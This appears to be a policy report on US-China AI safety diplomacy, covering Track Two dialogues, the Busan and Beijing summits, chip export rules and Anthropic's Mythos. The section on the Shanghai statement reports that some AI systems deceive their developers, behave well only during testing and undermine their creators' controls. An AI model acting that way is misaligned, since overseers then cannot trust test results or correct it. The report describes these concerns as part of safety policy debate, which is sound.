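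CnAISDA is a coalition of research institutions, not a government agency, so foreigners had reason to wonder whom it represented. Huo Fupeng, an official of China's economic planning agency, partly clarified this in July when he said that the institutions had founded the network "with the support of the government". He was speaking at the Shanghai conference's first plenary session on safety, which CnAISDA organized. According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed the government's support before.

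The session also produced a revised version of the voluntary promises Chinese AI companies had made in December 2024 to set up safety teams and test their models. The new version added a promise to take part in international dialogue on safety, and five more companies signed. It mentions "frontier" risks without defining them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek, whose R1 model had startled American competitors in January, was missing from the second round. It also reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed international commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, though compliance was uneven elsewhere too.

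CnAISDA mattered to talks with the United States mostly because it gave American testers a point of contact if they wanted to compare methods with Chinese testers. They had little occasion to contact it on their government's behalf, because there was no official dialogue and the American center was under orders to look for propaganda in Chinese models.

### The Shanghai statement

The best-known unofficial meeting of the year was the fourth International Dialogues on AI Safety, held from July 22 to 25, just before the Shanghai conference. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organized it with two Shanghai research institutes. Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell attended, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, and Fu Ying, who had led the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue.

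The group discussed AI systems that deceive the people who build or supervise them. If a model can behave well only during testing, a good test result is weak evidence of how it will act later. Earlier statements from the series had mostly treated such dangers as future risks. In Beijing in March 2024, for instance, the scientists proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without permission, seeks power or deceives its creators. The Shanghai statement said that some systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls, and it gave examples.

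The organizers list the statement's three recommendations on the website of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. First, governments should require developers to evaluate advanced models before release, let testers attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them afterwards. Second, countries should agree on red lines for AI behaviour that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. Third, researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add protections to a finished model.

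Verification is the main difficulty. A rival government that cannot inspect a model has little reason to trust a promise that it will not deceive its developers, and neither Washington nor Beijing was offering inspections. The statement leaves verification to the proposed international body, which did not exist and which the Trump administration would very likely have opposed.

The signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic; Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI; Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun; and two people from the think tank that Yu heads. Afterwards the scientists presented the text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Hinton, Yao and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. The official accounts of Hinton's meetings refer to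 safety in general terms and do not identify the risks discussed.

The organizers mention no matching session with American officials in their account. The series was not a US-China dialogue, since several of its leading Western members work in Canada or Britain. But in Shanghai that summer, scientists worried about AI could present their statement to the Chinese government within days of signing it.

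Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua also used the conference to hold a private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, with participants from four continents. On the main stage, Schmidt proposed red lines and personnel exchanges between the two countries, and Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, suggested regular dialogues on specific topics.

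### How many dialogues there were

Estimates of this unofficial activity usually come from Concordia AI. In September 2026, Kimmel wrote that Concordia counts 12 Track Two dialogues between China and the West, and a column in Jewish World Review that month also mentioned a dozen. Neither explains how the dialogues were counted. Kimmel presents the figure as covering the two years since Geneva, while the column counts from 2023 and includes Track 1.5 dialogues.

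An earlier count has a clearer basis. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China*, published on May 14, 2024, the day of the Geneva talks, used the organization's own database of Chinese-Western Track 1.5 and Track Two dialogues. It found eight since 2022 that focused on AI, only two of them mainly on frontier safety. By comparison, the United States and China alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects. The count of AI dialogues seems to count each series once, because the International Dialogues on AI Safety had met twice by then but appear as a single entry.

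Subtracting eight from twelve does not give the number of dialogues that started after official talks stopped, because the two counts cover different periods and "the West" includes more than the United States. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes a series of four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. The figures fit the impression, shared by Xiao and the Geopolitechs analyst, that experts kept meeting while officials did not, but they cannot show that unofficial dialogue grew to make up for the lack of official talks.

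According to the 2024 report, most participants were specialists in foreign policy or the military. Few scientists, companies or experts in fields such as biosecurity took part, although they knew the most about the risks under discussion.

### The Beijing agreement of October 2025

The dialogue on the digital economy run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund had a broader membership. Its eighth round, at the end of October, ended in a consensus agreement, which lists the two delegations but carries no signatures. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led eight Americans, including committee president Stephen Orlins, technology analyst Paul Triolo and Naomi Wilson of a technology trade association. None of the Americans listed worked for a company that builds frontier models. Xu Lin, the Green Fund's chairman,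 led a Chinese delegation at least twice as large, which included Xiao and the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association.

The text is dated October, but the delegations must have finished it later, because it mentions US terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China that Trump did not announce until December.

On AI, the agreement starts with the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. The participants found that it does not correspond neatly to American usage. According to the agreement, Americans who speak of AI security tend to mean weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. The delegations thought it more realistic for each country to keep its own tests and make the methods compatible, so that each could understand the other's results, than to settle on a single standard. They recommended official talks on this and wrote that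 there was "some urgency".

They also wanted the two governments to promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. In a discouraging precedent from 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable. A victim can rarely prove quickly who was behind an attack, and the October agreement contains no proposal for how either side would check compliance.

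Its proposal on loss of control is more original. The delegations asked for a high-level dialogue among leading laboratories and safety experts, protected from changes in relations between the two countries. Elsewhere they recommended joint support for red lines at the UN and suggested inviting Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks.

Some of the other recommendations are less convincing. The agreement lists biotechnology, along with health care and green technology, as a field for joint AI research that does not touch national security. This is odd because it also names biological weapons among the main American concerns, and officials in Washington would probably have objected.

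On chips, the Americans and Chinese agreed that US restrictions on the most advanced products would most likely continue. They proposed permits for chips with harmless uses, and a joint technical group to clarify the licensing rules and explain how a company could get off a control list. They proposed a separate but similar arrangement for rare earths, which China had begun to restrict.

The delegations called official contacts on digital issues "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained" and said that Track Two was often the only working venue for serious exchange. People who run Track Two dialogues have an interest in saying so, but the official record on AI risk supports them. The delegations wanted unofficial dialogues to lead first to Track 1.5 and then to Track One, with a formal link in 2026. They said governments could begin with less sensitive subjects and should bring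 more technical experts. They also asked for named contacts who would remain in place when administrations changed, which the Geneva dialogue had evidently lacked. They considered starting a separate dialogue on commercial AI and bringing in more companies.

### What experts could do without officials

Experts could do some of this work without either government. They could bring laboratories together to discuss loss of control, start a new dialogue that included companies, or continue defining terms. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting after Trump took office. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, published by China Focus at the University of California San Diego, argues that the teams' glossary survived the political disruption because private foundations paid for it and both countries had a use for it at home.

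Only governments could carry out most of the other recommendations, such as promising not to attack data centres, changing a chip licence or sharing what their intelligence agencies know about an AI incident. The Track Two soundings that Beran described had served a White House that wanted to restart military talks, but there is no sign that anyone in the White House in 2025 was looking for a way to resume AI talks. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits unofficial statements on AI safety with informing later official negotiations, but Washington and Beijing were not negotiating on AI safety at the time.

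The delegations in Beijing had some reason to expect a change, because Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, while the Beijing meeting was still under way. The agreement relies on the calmer relations that followed to make official talks possible in 2026.

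## The Busan meeting and the months after it

Trump and Xi met in Busan on October 30, 2025, for about 100 minutes, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. It was their first meeting in person since 2019, and it calmed a trade fight that had become much worse earlier that month. Xi mentioned AI as a possible field for cooperation, and there is no record of Trump's answer. Chinese scholars have since written that both governments committed at the meeting to cooperating on AI, but the published texts do not support this.

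### What each side published

*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same day, mentions AI once, in Xi's remarks. Xi saw "good potential" for the two countries to work together on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases. He added that the "competent departments" should strengthen dialogue and "carry out mutually beneficial cooperation". Nothing in the passage concerns AI's dangers, its military uses or the nuclear pledge. The other items are matters for police, bank regulators and health officials, and a joint project on AI in hospitals would have answered Xi's call just as well as talks on AI systems escaping human control.

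In a separate sentence, the ministry said the presidents had agreed to "enhance cooperation in economic, trade, energy and other fields" and encourage more exchanges between their peoples. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, quoted that sentence the next day. The phrase "other fields" could include AI or almost anything else. In the ministry's summary of the conversation, Trump mostly compliments Xi and looks forward to the summits that the two countries would host in 2026.

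The American texts are about trade. Trump's *Statement on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2025), which he posted online the same day, covers soybeans, rare earths, fentanyl and Alaskan oil and gas but does not mention AI or chips. On the flight home, Trump used the word "AI" once, according to Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2025), while boasting that foreign investment in the United States was paying for car plants, AI and other things. He said Xi had congratulated him on the investment. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), from November 1, lists ten Chinese actions and four American ones. Several concern semiconductors, but none concerns AI.

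Despite these omissions, Trump may have agreed with Xi's remark. But Beijing had good reason to publicize any agreement, and its own account includes none.

### Sun Chenghao's account of the meeting

Sun Chenghao gave a different version in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), which his centre at Tsinghua posted on May 13, 2026, the day Trump's state visit to Beijing began. He wrote that after Busan "both sides stated that they would continue" to advance mutually beneficial cooperation in AI. He took this as a sign that Washington sees a need to engage China on AI whichever party is in power, though one meeting is limited evidence for that. Xiao and colleagues reprinted the passage unchanged in their June report. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) has a stronger version, in which both sides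 expressed their "commitment" to promoting such cooperation further.

"Mutually beneficial cooperation" is Xi's phrase, and no American text contains it or anything like it, so on the published evidence it is wrong to attribute it to "both sides". The mistake is easy to make because Xi was talking about what the two countries could do together, and his sentence reads like a joint plan. It appeared as early as the day of the meeting, when MLex's *Xi, Trump agree to deepen economic ties, advance trade consensus* (2025), a summary of the Chinese statement for business readers, described "both sides agreeing" to expand exchanges on AI.

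Sun could cite a phone call on November 24. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Trump told Xi that he had very much enjoyed the Busan meeting and fully shared Xi's comments about the relationship. This is weak evidence of an American position on AI, because it is Beijing's account of a courtesy about relations in general.

The word "continue" is also doubtful, because the official AI talks had lapsed. Sun had sounded less hopeful three weeks after Busan, when he said that a focus on urgent issues such as export controls had produced intense competition, according to The Star's *Why US should adopt 'Chinese approach' in AI* (2025). In the Chinese readout, Xi used "continue" only about the trade teams' talks, and he asked for departments to "strengthen" dialogue on AI. Experts were still meeting in private, which could be called continuing dialogue, but they do not speak for either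 side.

"Commitment" is too strong a word for Xi's remarks on AI, which described potential and what departments should do but set no date and named no ministry. The same meeting did produce commitments on other subjects. Nearly every item in the White House fact sheet has the form "China will" or "The United States will", and some include quantities and deadlines, such as at least 25 million metric tons of soybeans a year through 2028. A year earlier in Lima, both governments had published almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons, but they published no such matching statement about AI at Busan.

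Xi's remark still matters. He told an American president in person that AI was a field for cooperation, more than six months before the two governments agreed on talks, and Chinese officials probably read it as permission to explore the subject. In effect, Xi proposed cooperation and the United States did not publicly respond.

### The trade truce

The presidents did settle a quarrel over technology. In September the US Commerce Department had extended its export restrictions to companies affiliated with firms already on its control lists. According to Kyle Chan of Brookings, this would have brought thousands more companies under US controls. Beijing thought the extension broke the spirit of talks held in Madrid that month. On October 9 China answered with broad new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. China dominates the processing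 of these metals.

In Busan each side agreed to shelve its new measure for a year. The United States suspended the affiliates rule from November 10 and halved its 20 percent fentanyl tariff. The average tariff on Chinese goods still stayed just below 50 percent, according to Michigan Public (2025). The White House said China also promised to issue general export licences for rare earths, gallium and germanium, end its investigations of American chip companies, and take steps to resume shipments of older types of chips from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch manufacturer.

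The two governments described even these terms differently. Ryan Hass noted that the White House said China would "effectively" eliminate its current and proposed controls on rare earths, while the Chinese version was much less sweeping. He called the result a shallow truce. Mira Rapp-Hooper pointed out that in June the administration had promised Beijing an indefinite pause on new technology export controls, and that nobody outside the talks knew whether Trump had renewed that promise in Busan.

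For AI, the most important part of the truce was the suspension of the affiliates rule, because export controls were what China had wanted to discuss in Geneva. Jonathan Czin, also in the Brookings collection, objected that Washington had traded away a type of control it used to treat as non-negotiable. Beijing had won a concession on export controls by cutting off supplies, without first having to discuss AI risk. Czin also thought the truce's length favoured China, because it would expire around the November 2026 midterm elections, when Trump would least want the deal to collapse.

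### Washington approves chips and Beijing holds back

The day before the Busan meeting, Trump called Nvidia's newest AI chip, the Blackwell, "super-duper" and said he might discuss it with Xi. Chips came up at the meeting, but Trump said afterwards that the Blackwell had not, Hunnicutt and Baptista reported for Reuters. He told reporters that China would talk to Nvidia about other chips and that the US government was "the arbitrator or the referee". Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the American side had concentrated on China's rare earth controls.

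By then the administration had already blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to meet US export limits, in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia warned investors in August that it would be "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market if it could not make a competitive chip that Washington would approve. Beijing was also discouraging Chinese firms from using the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington had already cleared, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025).

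On December 8 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. The Blackwell and its planned successor, the Rubin, stayed off limits. Trump wrote that he had told Xi about the decision and that "President Xi responded positively!", as quoted in Fortune (2025). He said the sales would be good for American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

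The formal rule took effect on January 15, 2026. Until then, officials would by default refuse a licence for such a chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now judge each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American buyers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who wants to use the chips remotely. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

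The same policy came with a higher US tariff on chips of this class, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The conditions in the bureau's summary concern American supply, military use and unauthorized access, and none covers how a Chinese developer tests the models it trains on the chips. Washington could have used the strict terms it was prepared to attach to the hardware to raise safety with Chinese companies, but it did not.

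For months the new policy produced no deliveries. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already said China was "rejecting" the H200. In early February the Financial Times reported that a US national security review was holding up the sales and that Chinese customers would not order until they knew the terms, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*. On February 24 David Peters, a Commerce Department official testifying to Congress about enforcement, said Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

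In March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sounded much more confident, saying the company had licences for "many customers in China" and was restarting production, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). A month later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said there had still been no sales, because China's central government wanted its companies to invest in domestic chips and had not let them buy, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Both statements can be true, since a company can hold licences and orders for months before it delivers anything, although Tom's Hardware (2026) treated them as conflicting. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing, but his explanation is plausible because Beijing had earlier discouraged purchases of the H20.

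### Calls between the leaders, and no AI talks

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on November 24. Xi wanted to "lengthen the list of cooperation and shorten the list of problems", and he set out China's position on Taiwan. Vice-Premier He Lifeng then held a video call with Treasury Secretary Bessent and Greer about carrying out what the presidents had agreed. According to a Xinhua report reproduced by Fudan University, the three men praised progress on the trade arrangements and promised to make full use of their consultation mechanism.

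The presidents spoke again on February 4, 2026. Xi said the Busan meeting had set the direction for relations, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also urged caution over arms sales to Taiwan, the headline point in Geopolitechs' *Readouts of Xi-Trump's First Call of 2026* (2026). Trump spoke afterwards about soybeans, oil and gas, and deliveries of aircraft engines, according to Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi Discuss Taiwan and Trade Ahead of Planned Summit* (2026). They also discussed Trump's visit to China, then planned for April, which was postponed more than once and took place in May.

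There is no public evidence that officials used these months to prepare AI talks. Neither government announced a delegation, an agenda or a preparatory meeting before the end of April, though officials may have held confidential discussions. When specialists at Fudan University traced how AI had reached the agenda of the Beijing summit, the first specific report of planned talks they cited was a Wall Street Journal article from May 6, a week before Trump arrived.

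Expert discussions continued at a forum in Hong Kong. Sun and other Chinese and American specialists argued there that limits on military AI could make it easier for the two countries to cooperate, Chen and Chen reported for the South China Morning Post.

### Why trade moved first

The simplest explanation is that each government could quickly hurt the other over trade. Chinese controls on rare earths, which Chan calls China's "ace of spades", threatened American factories, while American tariffs and export rules threatened Chinese exporters and technology companies. Before Busan, US tariffs were also due to rise in November, which gave the negotiators a deadline. The lack of talks on AI safety did no harm that a company or a voter would have noticed that autumn. Neither government had a comparable way to force the other to discuss dangerous models, and it is not clear that either wanted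 such talks badly enough to try.

Trade measures were also easier to exchange. Washington could suspend a rule or grant a licence on its own, and Beijing could order soybeans. For talks on AI safety, the two sides would first have had to agree on what to discuss and whom to send, and they had failed to agree on either in Geneva. Melanie Sisson of Brookings suspected that Trump preferred a series of single-issue deals to a comprehensive agreement. AI safety could have been one of those issues, but it lacked backers like the farmers and chip company that wanted trade measures.

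The administration often described AI as a race with China, which made talks harder to propose. In a discussion recorded by Brookings, Hass played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Hass said officials often used such language to justify more energy production and less regulation. Xiao and colleagues argue that treating China only as a rival may unite American politicians but leaves little room for cooperation on shared risks.

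The language of a race cannot be the whole explanation, because the same officials approved H200 sales to China. Kessler could present those sales as a way of winning, since they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nobody in the administration was making a similar case for safety talks in the months after Busan. In 2026, once officials saw a reason for such talks, the administration agreed to them without giving up the idea of a race.

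Beijing did not push very hard either. Xi asked "competent departments" to strengthen their exchanges, but no Chinese ministry is known to have followed up with a public proposal to Washington before May. No official on either side was clearly responsible for AI dialogue. On trade, by contrast, Bessent, Greer and He had met repeatedly in 2025 and had a list of promises to check on.

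## The Beijing summit of May 2026

Neither government pressed hard for AI talks in the months after Busan. That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, which it withheld from public release. Trump and Xi met in Beijing on May 14 and 15, and on May 19 China's Foreign Ministry said they had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The two leaders signed no agreement on AI safety, and neither government gave a date or agenda for the dialogue.

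### Mythos

Hackers often break into computers through unnoticed flaws in software. A model that finds such flaws can help defenders repair them, but it can also help attackers exploit them before they are repaired. According to Singer, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both found flaws that experts had missed for decades. He expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and gave access only to the US government and more than 40 partner organisations, for defensive work. That month, at a private meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's delegates to let Beijing use the model, and they refused. The New York Times revealed the exchange shortly before the summit, and *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site Highload, summarizes its report.

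The Singapore meeting was a Track Two dialogue hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, so the request did not formally come from the Chinese government. But US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. The White House National Security Council was alarmed, and some officials saw the request as more evidence that Beijing would use any channel to get the best American AI. They may be right, but a worried analyst could also have asked without instructions from Beijing.

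China's official reaction to Mythos changed within weeks, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments on the summit. Chinese officials first suspected that the model's abilities were American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Later they worried that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks, infrastructure and logistics exposed. Chinese commentators were blunter. Highload reported that one compared China to someone sharpening swords while the enemy sets up a machine gun.

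The resentment continued into August, when officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the newspaper that the concern was part of a wider anxiety about American AI companies, which can collect customers' data and share it with the US government or military.

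In Washington, the Treasury handled part of the response to Mythos. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale and urged the financial sector to prepare. In a May 14 interview (CNBC, 2026), he said that the Treasury had started with the 11 largest banks and was now working with the big regional ones. The banks were compiling data that the Treasury would share with small and community banks. Bessent was therefore responsible for protecting banks from AI-aided hacking while running the trade talks with China, which probably helps explain why he also handled AI.

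Lee thinks Mythos drove at least part of the momentum for talks before the summit. The timing supports her, since there had been no public sign of preparations before Anthropic's announcement. But according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fudan University, officials were considering a broader set of risks: frontier models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-source models. Mythos was not open-source, and Anthropic was already keeping it from terrorists and criminals. It probably made the talks seem urgent but did not determine the whole agenda.

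### The case for talking

Several American specialists argued for talks in the two weeks before the summit, but with different aims. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) took the limited release of Mythos as the signal to begin. They wanted the governments to work towards a common understanding of AI before negotiating specific outcomes. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the two countries could agree on measures to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military innovation.

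Singer made the most detailed case, on the day Trump's visit began. He argued that a conversation about extreme risks had become possible because China now took them more seriously than it had in 2024. His main example was Shanghai AI Lab, which had developed its own tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. This is good evidence that Chinese researchers took extreme risks seriously, but weaker evidence that the government did, since regulators in 2026 were still mostly concerned with the content AI systems produced.

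Singer wanted the two sides to start with how to test models. AI models are harder to test than cars because developers update them after release and users discover new abilities in them. Officials could compare ways of running "red teams", whose members try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. They should not reveal how they try to make models disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. Singer wanted AI companies to advise the US government on what to share, and officials to remember that the companies have their own interests.

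Singer rejected any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety promises. The specialists at Fudan University expected the talks to move towards export controls anyway. Reuters had reported that the two countries' trade teams were coordinating the AI discussions, and they took this as a sign that the dialogue would lean towards trade issues. Singer and the Fudan specialists both wanted talks, but they disagreed about whether the talks should cover chips, as the two delegations in Geneva had.

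The Fudan group also described American opponents and sceptics. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, accepted that a safety dialogue could help relations but wanted Washington to tighten export controls at the same time. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, thought that technology talks with China had long produced a lot of process and little substance. On this view, AI would play at most a symbolic role at the summit.

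### Five days of statements

Bessent and He Lifeng met on May 13 to prepare the economic side of the summit. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said they had discussed purchases, a board of trade and a board of investment. His list did not include AI.

Trump and Xi held their main talks the next morning in the Great Hall of the People. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the first Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), that afternoon. In it, Xi lists fields in which the two countries should cooperate, including health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement. The list omits AI, which he had mentioned in Busan.

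Bessent disclosed the talks on CNBC, but only after the host, Joe Kernen, asked about Anthropic and hackers. "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking," he said. The governments would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He attributed the talks to the American lead in AI and said Washington would put "U.S. values" into its best practices and then "roll those out to the world".

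Trump was vaguer in an interview with Bret Baier of Fox News, recorded on the morning of May 15 and transcribed by Senate Democrats. Baier asked whether there had been any agreement on guardrails. Trump answered that he and Xi had talked about it, then turned to power plants and the American lead, which he said had surprised Xi when they discussed it the night before. Asked again, he said there could be guardrails but that it was hard to set them up while the two countries were competing: "It really doesn't work that way too much." A few sentences later he said, "we want to have some guardrails."

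The presidents met again that day at Zhongnanhai, the Communist Party leadership's compound. *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the meeting, does not mention AI.

On the flight home Trump sounded more positive. He told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to another Senate Democrats transcript. When a reporter asked which ones, he said they were "the standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". The reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and Trump replied, "Could be, yeah."

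Late that night Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave a long account of the results, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He covered trade, Taiwan, student exchanges, Iran and Ukraine, but not AI. Wang reported the trade teams' other results, so their role does not explain the omission. Beijing may have been waiting to mention AI until the arrangements were firmer.

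The White House fact sheet, published two days later, does not mention AI either. It calls the boards of trade and investment the "cornerstone" of a "historic agreement" and lists 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases. The trade board covers only "non-sensitive goods", so it is an unlikely place to discuss frontier models.

Beijing confirmed the dialogue on May 19, when a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV asked about reports of an understanding on AI. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the presidents had held constructive exchanges and "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). Guo said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, but he did not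 mention guardrails, non-state actors or a protocol.

### An agreement to talk

Both governments had now said that there would be official talks, and The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) presented Guo's answer as confirmation of Bessent's statement. This is stronger evidence than existed after Busan, when only the Chinese side had reported Xi's remark about AI. But Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, so on the American side the announcement rested on interviews.

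The governments published no joint text and did not announce when or where officials would meet, how senior they would be, or what they would discuss. Bessent had spoken about misuse by non-state actors, but Guo's answer gave no sign that Beijing had accepted this as the subject. It was also unclear whether this was a new dialogue or a second round of the Geneva talks. Guo used the word "launch", while Fudan's specialists wrote that the two countries were resuming the earlier talks. The governments settled the formal arrangements only in September.

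Some news coverage gave the impression that the United States and China had already agreed on safety rules. CNBC (2026) reported that the countries had "unveiled a protocol on best practices", but Bessent had said only that they were "going to set up" one in the interview on which the story was based. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), published by Reuters, correctly reported that the protocol was still to come. The headline of Creative Collaboration's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* (2026) also correctly stated that "Nothing was signed."

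If Bessent had promised Beijing in a protocol that American developers would protect their models in a certain way, he would also have depended on the companies to keep that promise. He said that everything they did with the government on safety was voluntary, and he was wary of stifling innovation.

The summit announcement did not include chips. During the summit, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), but Nvidia had delivered none. Bessent told CNBC that the report was news to him. Greer said that export controls had not been a major topic. Trump told reporters on the plane that the H200 "didn't come up" and, moments later, that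 it had. He also said, as Lutnick had in April, that China preferred to develop its own chips.

On the day Bessent announced the talks, Anthropic, whose model had helped bring the two governments together, published a paper asking Washington to be stricter with China. The paper warned that Chinese laboratories could get within months of American models by exploiting loopholes in export controls, renting computing power abroad and distilling American models.

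### What "constructive strategic stability" means

The summit's main political result was that both governments said they would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Their wording differed slightly in order, and they defined the phrase differently.

Xi explained it in four parts: cooperation as the mainstay of the relationship, competition within proper limits, manageable differences, and a peace that both countries can expect to last. The Chinese side said it would guide relations for "the next three years and beyond", a period that covers the rest of Trump's term. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated the definition almost word for word at a press conference on the first day of talks (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 14, 2026*, 2026).

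Wang then said the bottom line was that both countries must abide by the three joint communiqués from the 1970s and 1980s that govern their relations, and respect each other's political systems, core interests and right to development. China counts Taiwan among its core interests.

The White House used the phrase once in its fact sheet and did not break it into parts. It added that the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity", words that Xi and Wang had not used in their definitions.

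*China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, by Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations (2026), argued that the ambiguity of "strategic stability" suited both governments. In Washington, the term often means reducing the risk of conflict between rival powers. Beijing also uses it to ask the United States to show restraint on Taiwan and stop treating the relationship mainly as a competition. Liu thought Trump wanted visible deals before the midterm elections, while Xi wanted time and recognition.

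Andrew Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, an analysis for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gave more weight to the American addition of "fairness and reciprocity". He took this to mean that Washington would support the idea only as long as it served American interests. The White House did not say this, and the words could also be Trump's usual vocabulary for trade.

*Trump and Xi Left the Hardest Questions for Next Time* (2026), by the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, warned that Chinese officials would bring up the agreed phrase whenever the United States did something they disliked. Scholars at Fudan University saw the phrase as real progress. They described the period after Busan as "tactical stability", a short and fragile truce, and thought relations were now moving to a steadier stage.

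Neither side's definition mentioned AI, but Beijing could use its own to add to its old complaints about export controls. It could now argue that new chip restrictions violate the right to development and exceed the "proper limits" of competition. An American official could reply that Washington had never accepted either term.

### Early verdicts

Specialists agreed that the summit had produced few firm commitments but disagreed about whether the AI dialogue was one of its important results. Lee named two developments to watch, the discussion of a safety protocol and deliveries of H200 chips. She thought fear of American hacking tools gave Beijing a reason to support rules on misuse and communication in a crisis. But China also hoped that AI agents would let it leap ahead, so it would probably pursue regulation and faster deployment at the same time.

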